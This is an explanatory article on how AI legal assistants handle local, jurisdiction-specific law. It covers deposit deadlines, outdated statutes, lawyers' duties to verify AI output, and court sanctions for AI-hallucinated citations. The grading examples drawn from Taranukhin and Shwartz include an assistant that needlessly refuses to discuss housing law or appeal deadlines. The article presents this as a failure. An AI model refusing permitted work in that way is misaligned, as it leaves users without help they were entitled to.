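# Local legal rules as a test of whether AI legal assistants know their limits

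## Why a general legal answer can be wrong in a particular place

AI legal assistants are programs that answer legal questions in ordinary language. Most run on a large language model, a statistical system trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Lawyers use these assistants for research and drafting, and people without a lawyer use them to learn their legal position with a landlord, an employer or a court. Much of this law varies by jurisdiction, meaning a place or court system with its own law, such as a US state, a country or a federal district. An answer that is correct in most jurisdictions can therefore be wrong in the one where the person asking lives.

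### One question, six deadlines

Take a tenant who has moved out and wants to know how long the landlord may keep the security deposit, the sum (usually one or two months' rent) that a landlord holds against damage or a broken lease. In California the landlord has 21 days. Within that time, according to California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*, the landlord must return either the whole deposit or what remains of it with an itemized list of deductions. Other states set other deadlines for an ordinary home lease:

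| State | Landlord's deadline | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 14 days | General Obligations Law § 7-108 |
| California | 21 days | Civil Code § 1950.5 |
| Florida | 15 days to return the deposit, or 30 days to give notice of a claim on it | Florida Statutes § 83.49 |
| Texas | 30 days | Property Code § 92.103 |
| Washington | 30 days | Revised Code of Washington (RCW) 59.18.280 |
| Alabama | 60 days | Alabama Code § 35-9A-201 |

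The New York and Washington figures come from the official codes published by the New York State Senate (*Deposits made by tenants of non-rent stabilized dwelling units*) and the Washington State Legislature (*RCW 59.18.280*). Florida's two periods appear in a 2025 bill, posted on the Florida Senate's website, that rewords the section but keeps both periods. The Texas and Alabama figures come from commercial reprints, Justia's *Section 92.103. Obligation to Refund* (2024) and FindLaw's *Security Deposits; Prepaid Rent*.

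An assistant that answers "30 days" everywhere is right in Texas and Washington, half right in Florida and wrong in the other three states. A New York landlord who relies on that answer and sends the list of deductions on day 25 has already forfeited the right to keep any of the deposit, even for real damage. An Alabama tenant who sues on day 31 is about a month early. Answering "between 14 and 60 days, depending on the state" would be true of these six states but wouldn't help someone who needs a specific date.

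Even knowing the state may not be enough, because the deadline can also depend on the type of rental. Washington allows 14 days, not 30, when the tenant rented a space for a mobile home, under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 59.20.180*. Texas allows 60 days for a commercial lease, under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3190*. New York's 14-day rule does not cover rent-controlled apartments or several kinds of housing for older people.

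### The layers of law

These deadlines all come from statutes, which are laws that a legislature has passed. Statutes are one of several layers of law, and a rule in any layer can change the answer.

A constitution overrides statutes, so courts will not enforce a statute that conflicts with it. The United States has a federal constitution and one for each state, so a law that survives a challenge under the federal constitution may still be struck down under a state's. Regulations rank below statutes and are the detailed rules that government agencies make under powers a legislature has given them.

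Court decisions, or case law, settle what the other texts mean and fill gaps they leave. For example, in *Silver v. Rudeen Mgmt. Co*, a Washington tenant sued a landlord between two and three years after the deposit statement was due. The deposit statute, RCW 59.18.280, sets no time limit for a tenant's suit, so the state's Supreme Court had to decide which of Washington's general limits applied. It chose three years, a limit that someone reading only the statute would not have found.

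Cities and counties add their own ordinances to state law. Under chapter 49 of its Administrative Code, San Francisco requires landlords to pay interest every year on deposits they have held for more than a year. The San Francisco Rent Board lists the rate as 4.2% for March 2026 to February 2027, down from 5.0% the year before, which comes to $126 on a $3,000 deposit. In Illinois, Cook County's landlord and tenant ordinance covers almost all rental units in the suburbs, but Chicago, Evanston and Mount Prospect are exempt because they have their own ordinances, so the right answer can depend on which side of a city boundary the building is on.

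Courts also make rules for their own proceedings. In a federal civil case, the losing side ordinarily has 30 days to file a notice of appeal under Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. The next paragraph of the rule allows 60 days when the United States or a federal agency is a party. In the main example in *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a person who has lost a case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline is 30 days. An assistant that says yes can cite a real rule on the right subject and still be wrong. Each federal district court adds its own rules on matters such as the length of a brief, and a single judge may also issue a standing order, which is a set of instructions for the cases before that judge. Below, "local rule" means any requirement that differs between jurisdictions, from a state statute to one judge's standing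 order.

### Which rule binds, and on what date

Lawyers call a rule that most jurisdictions follow the majority rule, and one that only a few follow a minority rule. In most US states, for example, an injured person who was partly at fault can recover reduced compensation, but in a few, including Alabama and Maryland, that fault can bar them from recovering anything. The labels only describe how common a rule is, and a Maryland judge applies Maryland's rule no matter how many other states have abandoned it.

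Courts must follow controlling authority, which is the statute, regulation, court rule or decision that governs in the place and on the date in question. Other material is at most persuasive, so a court may consider it but need not follow it. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of a genuine order from a California trial court offered as controlling law in a housing dispute in British Columbia, where it has no force. They propose that evaluators accept a legal claim only if the authority behind it exists, applies in the jurisdiction, is current, has the status stated in the answer, and supports the point.

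Outdated rules are easy to miss, because a law usually keeps its name and number when its content changes. When the dispute in *Silver* arose, in 2014 or 2015, Washington's RCW 59.18.280 gave landlords 14 days to return a deposit. A later version, shown in Casemine's *Wash. Rev. Code § 59.18.280*, gave them 21, and the current text gives 30. Alabama's deadline was 35 days in Justia's *Section 35-9A-201 Security deposits; prepaid rent* (2009) and is now 60. California's deadline is still 21 days, but a new law listed in the California Department of Real Estate's *Real Estate-Related 2025 End-of-Year Chaptered Bill Summaries* (2025) requires a landlord who received the deposit or rent electronically to return the deposit electronically, unless both sides agree otherwise in writing.

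### How a language model arrives at an answer

Training adjusts a language model's internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next piece of a text. When the model answers a question from memory, without looking anything up, it writes the continuation that training has made likely. It has no copy of the California Civil Code to open at section 1950.5. A rule repeated on thousands of web pages influences the model's numbers much more than one that few pages mention. Researchers call rarely mentioned facts long-tail knowledge, and many local rules fall into this category.

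Outdated legal text influences a model's answers as well as current text. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, asked models from late 2024 the deposit question for Los Angeles. In the response they print, the model correctly gave 21 days and cited section 1950.5(g)(1). The 21-day rule is now at (h)(1), so they marked the response as a minor error. An older copy of the section on the Santa Clara County Superior Court's website has the rule at (g)(1), so the model most likely reproduced the numbering of an earlier version. Only the numbering had changed in this case, but reproducing an earlier version of Washington's law would give a wrong deadline.

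Retrieval is the usual remedy. The system searches a collection of legal texts and gives the model the passages it finds before the model answers. This can supply a rule that is rare in the training text or newer than it, and it lets the user open the source. But the answer then depends on what the search finds. Solid Ground, a Seattle charity that helps tenants, has a resource page that describes RCW 59.18.280 as "Deposit statement in 21 days". A search that found this page, or Casemine's copy of the statute, would give the model a superseded deadline under the correct section number.

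A legal citation can be fabricated, meaning the case or law does not exist, or misused, meaning it is real but does not support the point. When Curran and colleagues asked what happens in Sydney if a defendant flees before the final court date, one model answered that the court may issue an arrest warrant, citing section 176(1) of the Crimes (Administration of Sentences) Act 1999. The Act is real, but section 176(1) covers applications by offenders whose parole or correction orders the authorities have revoked.

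### Four errors, and the one that checking misses

An assistant can get a question about local law wrong by inventing a law, applying another place's law, applying an outdated law, or omitting a local requirement. These errors can overlap, but they need different checks.

An invented law is the easiest error to catch because a search for it finds nothing. It was also rare in the test by Curran and colleagues, where the model named a nonexistent law in 0.5% of responses. A law from another place is harder to catch because a search will find it. If the assistant tells a New York tenant "21 days" and cites the California Civil Code, the reader can see the mistake from the citation, but not if the assistant gives only the number. An outdated version of the right law is harder still to catch because the place and section number are correct. The reader has to check the current official text, since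 an old copy would match the wrong answer.

A San Francisco tenant who has lived in an apartment for three years might ask what the landlord owes and when. An assistant might reply that the landlord must return the deposit within 21 days, less itemized deductions, and cite section 1950.5 correctly. Every statement is true and supported by a real, current source, but the answer omits the interest the tenant is also owed. Checkers ordinarily compare each statement in an answer with its source, which doesn't reveal what the answer left out. Rereading section 1950.5 wouldn't help either, because the interest requirement is in the city's code. To find it, a checker must already know enough to ask whether the city has added any requirements.

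No answer can mention everything, so an omission must meet some threshold before it counts as an error. Taranukhin and Shwartz call a statement consequential if changing its truth would plausibly change the user's action, deadline, remedy or right, among other things. The same test works for omissions. By that test, leaving out the interest is clearly an error, but leaving out the history of the ordinance is not.

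### What "knowing its limits" looks like from outside

A user cannot inspect a model to find out whether its training covered San Francisco's ordinance. What a user or a tester can observe is the response, so "knowing its limits" has to mean something about responses. For the deposit question, four are acceptable, depending on what the user has supplied and what the assistant has to go on:

- It answers correctly for the place and date, including any local requirement that matters.
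- It asks where the property is, when the question leaves that out.
- It answers conditionally, for example "21 days if this is a home in California; your city may add to that".
- It declines, stating that it cannot answer or that no authority it has seen settles the point.

Declining in this way is called abstention. Asking for the place and stating conditions are both forms of scoping, which means finding out or stating the place, court, date and sources to which an answer applies. Choosing well among the four options requires some signal of when an answer is likely to be wrong, so calibration matters. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

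Taranukhin and Shwartz show how to grade such responses with a few examples whose answers they wrote themselves. In one, a user writes that the landlord will not repair the heat and asks how many days they have to file a claim, but does not say where they live. The answer "Generally 30 days" fails because no authority supports a universal deadline. A flat refusal to discuss housing law also fails, though it contains nothing false, because the assistant could safely have explained the usual steps for requesting a repair. The passing answer explains those steps and asks for the location and the date of the tenant's notice before stating any deadline.

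They apply the same standard to a user who has lost a federal case against a private company and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. The ordinary rule fits these facts, so a plain "yes" with the right citation passes. An assistant fails if it refuses to discuss appeal deadlines until a lawyer has reviewed the file. That refusal is an unnecessary abstention, because the assistant could have answered correctly.

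## What the duty of competence asks of a lawyer who uses AI

A lawyer who passes on an assistant's wrong answer is responsible for it under professional rules that predate language models. Each US state has its own rules, usually issued by its highest court, and most follow the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template that the American Bar Association (ABA) first adopted in 1983. The ABA is a voluntary association that does not license lawyers, so a model rule binds a lawyer only in the form that a state has adopted.

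Those forms differ even on competence. Model Rule 1.1 requires a lawyer to provide competent representation. California's Rule 1.1 forbids only intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated failures of competence. A single careless mistake could therefore breach the model rule but not California's.

### The Model Rules

Model Rule 1.1 defines competence as the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the work. Under Comment 2, a lawyer who lacks some of this at the outset can become competent in an unfamiliar field by studying it or by associating with a lawyer who is already competent in it.

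Suppose a Pennsylvania lawyer has a client who slipped in a Maryland store and must sue there. The client lost $100,000 and was 20% at fault. Pennsylvania's rule would reduce the compensation to $80,000, but Maryland's would bar the claim. The lawyer can read Maryland's cases or bring in a Maryland lawyer. Asking an AI assistant counts as study at most, because an assistant isn't a lawyer of established competence. Comment 2 also describes identifying the kind of legal problem a situation involves as perhaps the most fundamental legal skill, which here means noticing that Maryland's law matters.

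Comments 5 and 8 also bear on AI. Under Comment 5, the attention a matter needs depends partly on what is at stake. Under Comment 8, as quoted in the Daily Journal, lawyers should keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology".

Several other model rules apply alongside Rule 1.1:

- Rule 3.3, on candor, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court. A lawyer must also disclose authority from the controlling jurisdiction that the lawyer knows to be directly against the client, if the other side has not.
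- Rules 5.1 and 5.3 make managers and supervisors responsible for reasonable efforts to see that other lawyers, staff and outside helpers work in line with the rules.
- Rule 1.4 requires a lawyer to explain enough for the client to make informed decisions.
- Rule 5.5 restricts practice outside the states where a lawyer holds a license. It allows some temporary work elsewhere, for example alongside a local lawyer who takes an active part.

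The candor rule covers only what a lawyer knows, which leaves a gap that matters for local law. If the Pennsylvania lawyer never looks at Maryland's cases, the lawyer doesn't know of the adverse authority and so hasn't knowingly hidden it. The lawyer has instead breached the duty of competence by failing to look.

### How much checking the ABA expects

In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI, which is software that produces text or other content on request. Under the opinion, which is advisory, a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, but may draw on someone else's expertise for this.

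The committee wrote that relying on a tool's output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could violate Rule 1.1, and that the appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarize many long contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set, compared those contracts with the summaries, and found the summaries accurate. A tool designed for legal work may also need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives good reason to rely on it.

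The committee was stricter about court filings. A lawyer must review AI-assisted material before submitting it, including the analysis and citations, and correct any errors. The committee counted omitting controlling authority as an error, so the lawyer must also check for what the draft leaves out. It did not require lawyers to tell clients about every use of AI, but they must answer if a client asks and consult the client when the output will influence a significant decision, for example when the AI is used to assess how a lawsuit is likely to end.

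State and local bar associations have since added their own guidance. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on October 31, include separate guidelines on verifying AI-assisted work, court submissions and "consequential uses". A New York City Bar Association committee wants a national framework written into the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

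AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own. In a draft advisory opinion, the Florida Bar proposes that they never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment (described in Robert, 2026, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*).

### California's unfinished amendments

In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar, the agency that regulates the state's lawyers, to consider moving its AI guidance into the comments to the professional rules. The State Bar's ethics committee responded in March 2026 with proposals covering six rules. Under the proposed comment to Rule 1.1, a lawyer "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. LawSites (2026), legal journalist Bob Ambrogi's blog, noted that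 the draft made no exception for routine tasks or low-stakes matters.

The committee revised the proposed comment after the first public comment period closed on May 4. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the second version. A lawyer would have to exercise professional judgment over every aspect of using AI, including its inputs and outputs. The explicit duty to verify now applies to legal authorities. A lawyer who cites one to a client or another party would have to verify that it exists and is accurate, and the candor rule covers citations to a court. The summary omits the earlier requirement to "independently review, verify" any output. This change matters for a question like the Maryland one because an assistant can give a wrong answer without citing anything.

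Comments on the second version closed on August 6, but the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists the AI amendments as open for comment again until January 12, 2027. As of early December 2026, they remain proposals, and the wording may change again. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) told the State Bar's trustees in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* that the Supreme Court would also have to adopt any changes.

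The proposals might also have less force, if adopted, than some coverage suggests. They would amend the comments to the rules, and under California's Rule 1.0(c) a comment helps interpret a rule but is not itself a basis for discipline. LawSites, however, described the proposals as making AI obligations part of the enforceable rules.

The guidance that Mohebbi and Brewer submitted, which the trustees approved in May, is stricter than the second version of the comment. Under the guidance, lawyers are responsible for reviewing and approving all outputs, and they should increase oversight as a system becomes more autonomous. They should also reassess a tool when they use it for new legal tasks, which could reasonably include answering questions about a second state's law.

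California also has a new statute, Senate Bill 574, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify AI output in general, but bars them from filing a paper containing any citation they have not personally verified (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*). In an alert that Carolino quotes, the law firm Holland & Knight noted that the filing requirement covers every citation, including those from a junior lawyer or an old brief.

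Holland & Knight suggested that reasonable verification may mean confirming that an authority exists, is still good law and supports the point. This list omits one of Taranukhin and Shwartz's conditions for accepting a legal claim, that the authority applies in the jurisdiction. Pennsylvania's statute on shared fault would pass all three checks and still give the Maryland client the wrong answer.

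### What a signature represents in Texas

Texas has approached the problem through the signature on a court filing. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), issued on June 26 as Misc. Docket No. 26-9054, would rewrite the rule on what a person represents to the court by signing. Under the existing rule, the signer certifies having read the paper and, after reasonable inquiry, believing that it is not both groundless and brought in bad faith or to harass. Under the new one, the signer would represent two things:

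1. The signer has reviewed the filing and "verified its accuracy", which includes making sure that nobody has invented a citation, a quotation or a court's holding.
2. To the best of the signer's knowledge after reasonable inquiry, the filing is not groundless, brought in bad faith or brought to harass.

Only the second is qualified by knowledge and reasonable inquiry. On a literal reading, a lawyer who checked carefully but missed a fabricated case would have made an untrue representation under the first, although any sanction would have to be proportionate. The rule would apply whether or not AI was used, and it would also apply to people who represent themselves.

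The rule applies less clearly to a real authority from the wrong jurisdiction. The phrase "verified its accuracy" is broad enough to cover one, but according to the court's comment, the rule is not meant to govern disputes about the interpretation, application or persuasive force of existing authorities. A lawyer who presented a real California decision as binding on a Texas court could argue that the dispute was about its application. The court might then have to ask whether the filing was groundless and whether the lawyer had made a reasonable inquiry.

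The court expected the amendments to take effect on October 1, 2026, after a further order making them final. The list of orders published by the Supreme Court of Texas (2026) shows the preliminary approval but no final order in entries up to September 22. The court may have approved the amendments in the last days before October 1, postponed them or changed them. Anyone filing in Texas should find a final order before treating the new wording as law.

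### England's Ayinde judgment

England's High Court set out a firmer duty in June 2025 in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which it decided together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. Both involved citations to cases that did not exist. The judges held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check it against authoritative sources, such as the government's database of legislation and the National Archives' database of judgments, before using it in their work.

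This duty differs from the one in the American texts. It covers advice to clients as well as court filings. Opinion 512 allows a lighter duty for a tool with a good record, but the judges did not. They also specified what to check against. This helps with outdated law, because a lawyer who opens the official text is less likely to be misled by an old copy on a charity's website. The duty also extends to lawyers who rely on research that someone else has done with AI, such as the solicitor in *Al-Haroun*, who relied on his client's research.

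The judgment is not binding in the United States, and it covers only legal research. An English lawyer who asks AI to summarize emails would have to look to the general professional rules.

### Courts disagree about disclosing AI use

Many courts have also issued orders about AI in the papers lawyers file, and some of these conflict. Take a brief that a lawyer drafts with ChatGPT and then checks line by line, and another that a lawyer writes without AI. Three federal trial courts treat them differently:

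| Court | Brief drafted with ChatGPT and checked | Brief written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Nina Wang, District of Colorado | Needs a certification signed by everyone who contributed to the drafting | Needs a certification that no generative AI was used |
| Northern District of Texas | Needs a disclosure on the first page, under a set heading | Needs nothing |
| Western District of North Carolina | Cannot meet the requirement to certify that AI did not help | Needs that certification |

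The Colorado requirements come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* and apply only to cases before one judge. According to Reason (2026), a litigant challenged what appears to be the same order on constitutional grounds, including compelled speech, and the court rejected the arguments as meritless. Yeary (2026) quotes the Texas rule, Local Civil Rule 7.2(f)(1), which also lets the judge require the lawyer to identify the parts prepared with AI. The North Carolina certification appears in Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. The North Carolina order exempts AI built into standard research services such as Westlaw and Lexis, so it is not a complete ban.

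The requirement can change again on appeal. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado, will require lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. The court can penalize violations from the start of 2027, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). The Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Texas, considered an AI rule and decided against it. In Chicago, Judge Gabriel Fuentes withdrew an AI order that he had come to see as unnecessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's tracker.

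State courts vary as well. The probate courts in Denton County, Texas, want an AI certification in every case, whether or not anyone used AI, according to TXdocs' *DECEMBER 2025* (2025), an update from a company that supplies legal forms. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires someone responsible for the document to have verified any part that AI produced or modified. Connecticut's judges require independent verification of AI-produced citations and evidence, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

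Courts also disagree on who must do the checking. Judge Wang accepts a review by "the filer or another human". California's statute will require lawyers to verify citations personally. The title of Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) indicates a still more specific demand. A firm that assigns the job to a paralegal could satisfy one court but not another.

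All of these are local rules in the sense used here, and an assistant can miss them like any others. It could draft a brief for the Northern District of Texas in which every case is real and every argument is sound, but leave off the required heading. Comparing the draft with its sources wouldn't reveal the omission.

### Two readings of the duty

The professional rules and guidance support two readings of how much a lawyer must check. Under the every-output reading, a lawyer must check everything an assistant produces before using it for a client. California's first draft came closest to this, and *Ayinde* takes the same approach to legal research. Under the risk-based reading, how much to check depends on the stakes and on how reliable the tool has proved at the task. Opinion 512 takes this approach to work that will not go to a court, and Comment 5 to Rule 1.1 supports it. California's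 new statute uses both approaches, requiring reasonable steps for output in general and personal verification of citations in filings.

The main argument for checking everything is that a wrong answer about local law looks like a right one. "30 days" reads the same whether the property is in Texas or Alabama. A lawyer who decides in advance which answers to check must choose without knowing which are wrong. A busy lawyer also has an incentive to treat a question as routine and skip the check.

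The main argument against it is the work it would require. *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* (Stephens, 2026) considers an agent told to find the gaps in an opponent's brief, research the counterarguments and draft a response. The agent makes many decisions along the way that the lawyer never sees. If "output" means only the final draft, checking it may miss an error made early on. If it means every step, the lawyer has to redo the work and the tool saves no time. Stephens works for Steno, which sells services to lawyers, and the July 2026 article criticizes first-draft wording that the State Bar's committee had already revised in June. The difficulty is still real, because an agent that wrongly decides early on that Pennsylvania law governs could produce a draft whose citations are all accurate but whose argument is irrelevant.

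The cost argument is much weaker for a single question of law, where checking may mean opening one statute or a few cases. In the Maryland example, the assistant replies that the client can recover $80,000 and cites Pennsylvania's statute on shared fault. Under the every-output reading, the lawyer must check this reply, but comparing it only with the cited source would not reveal the error, because the statute is real, current and accurately described. To catch the error, the lawyer must ask which state's law applies and then look for Maryland authority, such as *Coleman v. Soccer Association of Columbia* (2013), in which the state's highest court declined to abandon its rule.

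Applied properly, both readings require a full check here. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer's experience with an assistant can justify lighter checking, and the assistant may have answered Pennsylvania injury questions well for two years. But Pennsylvania follows the majority approach of reducing compensation, so an assistant that gave the majority rule everywhere would have the same good record and be wrong about Maryland every time. The stakes also justify a full check, since the answer decides whether the client has a claim at all.

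They come apart on larger jobs. Suppose a company that owns rental housing wants a table of deposit deadlines in all 50 states, and the assistant gets five of them wrong. The every-output reading requires 50 checks. A lawyer who borrowed the method from Opinion 512's contract example might check ten states at random and trust the rest if all ten were right. The chance that the ten include none of the five errors is

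$$\frac{\binom{45}{10}}{\binom{50}{10}} \approx 0.31,$$

so nearly a third of the time the lawyer would find nothing wrong and send the client five wrong deadlines. Checking 20 states would reduce the chance to about 7%. A sample can give a fair estimate of how often the assistant is wrong, but the client needs to know which states it is wrong about. The company's manager in Alabama gets no benefit from an average.

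When a client will act on a statement of another state's law, it is therefore safer to read the duty as requiring a check of every output, provided the lawyer starts from the place whose law applies and not from the assistant's citation. The later section on supervising an assistant explains how to do this. The risk-based reading suits work where an error is easy to notice or does little harm, such as a first list of issues to research. It would also allow a lighter check of the 50-state table if the client only wanted a rough idea of how much deadlines vary.

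With either kind of checking, the Pennsylvania lawyer would still need authority under Rule 5.5 to handle the Maryland case. Appearing in a Maryland court would ordinarily require the court's permission and a Maryland lawyer as co-counsel. Bringing in the Maryland lawyer early would also satisfy Rule 1.1, and a Maryland injury lawyer would probably ask about the client's share of the fault before anyone consulted an assistant.

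## What court sanctions for AI-assisted filings show

Courts have already dealt with many lawyers who did not check an assistant's work. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023 the claimant's lawyers researched a brief with ChatGPT and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge falsely named on the opinions.

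*Mata* is an early entry in Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of court decisions about hallucinations, or false material generated by AI. Journalists, law firms and at least one federal appeals court have used its running total to show the scale of the problem.

### How a case enters the database

Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). It had grown to 1,598 cases by June 2026 (Joanna Goodman, *Law Society Gazette*, 2026), 2,203 by October (Demir, *Commit or Abstain?*, 2026) and 2,334 by November (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

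| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | |
| June 9, 2026 | 1,598 | 5.5 |
| October 19, 2026 | 2,203 | 4.6 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | 3.7 |

Of the 2,203 cases in October, 1,264 dated from 2026, and 933 (42%) included a misused citation to a real authority. A case can involve both misused and fabricated citations, as *Mata* did.

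Before a case appears in the database, somebody must notice the error. A court or tribunal must then discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and find or imply that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin must also come across the decision, through a referral, a targeted search or automated extraction. His coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. He also includes some decisions in which the court did not confirm an allegation of AI use, which he describes as a judgment call.

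It can be hard to tell whether AI produced a fictitious citation. In *State v. Smith*, decided on December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked the brief well enough, but said that no generative AI was used to write the section containing them. The court struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them and referred her for possible discipline, without deciding where the citations had come from. A tracker run by Axis Intelligence still listed the case as an AI incident, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

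Totals also depend on which cases are included. Charlotin had counted 59 UK cases by June. Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, compiled by an English barrister, had reached 100 by late October, counting suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

The database counts decisions, and many of them imposed no penalty. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analyzed the 1,492 US entries on October 12. It found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction, and 158 gave a dollar figure, with a median of $3,000. Others recorded warnings or orders to explain.

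### What lawyers filed, and who caught it

Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, represented a security company suing the city. In April 2025 the city asked a federal court to dismiss the case, and Wilson filed an opposing brief drafted with AI. About two weeks later the city told the court that four of the cases she cited did not exist and that some of her quotations were not in the opinions she cited. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes what followed.

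The court could not find the four cases either, and gave Wilson until September to produce them or explain why she couldn't. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing she offered three other cases, which came from different years and courts or had slightly different names. She admitted using AI and being unable to find the cases only when the judge questioned her. The judge also found that she had misrepresented the legal significance of seven other cases, and ordered her to pay $7,500.

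On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended Wilson indefinitely, only partly because of the fabricated cases. The disciplinary complaint covered five client matters. In one, a couple in a dispute over a roof won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. That dispute had reached court in 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. Her suspension therefore does not show how another lawyer would be sanctioned for four fabricated citations alone.

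In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the defendants told the court in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. Within a day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with generative AI without verifying its citations. He filed a corrected version, but *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he had removed the quotation marks and left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 personally. It did not sanction his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

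An Oregon federal court called a similar correction a coverup in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The correction removed the fake cases from the filing but left the statements of law. The case led to $110,204 in penalties and fees, the largest amount Vaquill found against a US lawyer. Clients act on the statement of law, so deleting a bad citation doesn't help a client who has received the wrong deadline.

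A second Delaware case, in federal court, involved local counsel, meaning a locally licensed lawyer who works with lawyers from elsewhere. The court found AI-fabricated authorities in a 2025 brief. In November 2026 a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. The judge spared local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Local counsel is ordinarily the person most likely to notice a missing Delaware requirement, but has little chance to do so when the brief arrives at the last minute.

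AI tools made for lawyers have caused trouble too. A federal court in New York ruled in *Mercante v. Tarzia* on October 2, 2026. Demir describes how the person who wrote the filings admitted taking legal propositions from an AI tool in Westlaw without confirming them. That April, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had considered *United States v. Farris*, in which a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The judges warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

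In England, a junior associate at the law firm Pinsent Masons prepared an application in *Cork v Smith* with an AI tool that the firm was testing. When the judge queried a citation, the associate replied with an AI-generated explanation that was also inaccurate. The lawyers in charge of the case did not know that the associate had used AI. The firm apologized and referred itself to its regulator.

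Unusually, the judge could read the associate's chat with the tool, which had repeatedly reminded the associate to check citations against authoritative sources. Goodman treats the episode as a failure of governance, since a check of the original citations would have caught the error. The episode also shows a weakness of general reminders, because a tool that tells users to check everything has not abstained on anything and does not help a busy associate find the answer most likely to be wrong.

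### Cases that turned on a local rule

In each of these cases, the court objected to how the lawyers had used citations. The database also includes cases where the law of a particular court or place mattered.

In April 2023, two months before the *Mata* ruling, a lawyer was fined by Brazil's Superior Electoral Court after asking to join a case as an *amicus curiae*, an outsider who offers arguments to help the court. The lawyer had attached a fable co-written with ChatGPT. Brazil's general code of civil procedure allows such outsiders, but a 2016 resolution of the electoral court bars them from electoral proceedings. The court held that the filing was inapplicable and that the lawyer had acted in bad faith. It ordered the petition removed from the file and set the fine at 2,604 reais.

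Most Brazilian courts would have considered the request, but this one would not. Anyone who relies on the general rule will miss this kind of local exception. The lawyer may have made the mistake without ChatGPT's help, since Charlotin's entry connects the program only with the fable. The entry also classifies the problem as a fabricated exhibit or submission, so someone searching the database's categories for missed local rules could easily overlook it.

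In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, decided in May 2023, a man representing himself argued that Western Australia's Court of Appeal could transfer criminal proceedings to a court in another state. The authorities he cited for this power did not exist, and the judges found no other basis for a transfer. They suspected he had used a program such as ChatGPT. They dismissed the appeal, whose other grounds also had no merit, and imposed no penalty.

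The fabricated citations made Nash's mistake about the court's powers easier to see. Australian law allows some civil cases to be transferred between states. If Nash had cited a real decision about such a transfer, a search would have found it, and the judges would have had to explain why it did not apply to a criminal case.

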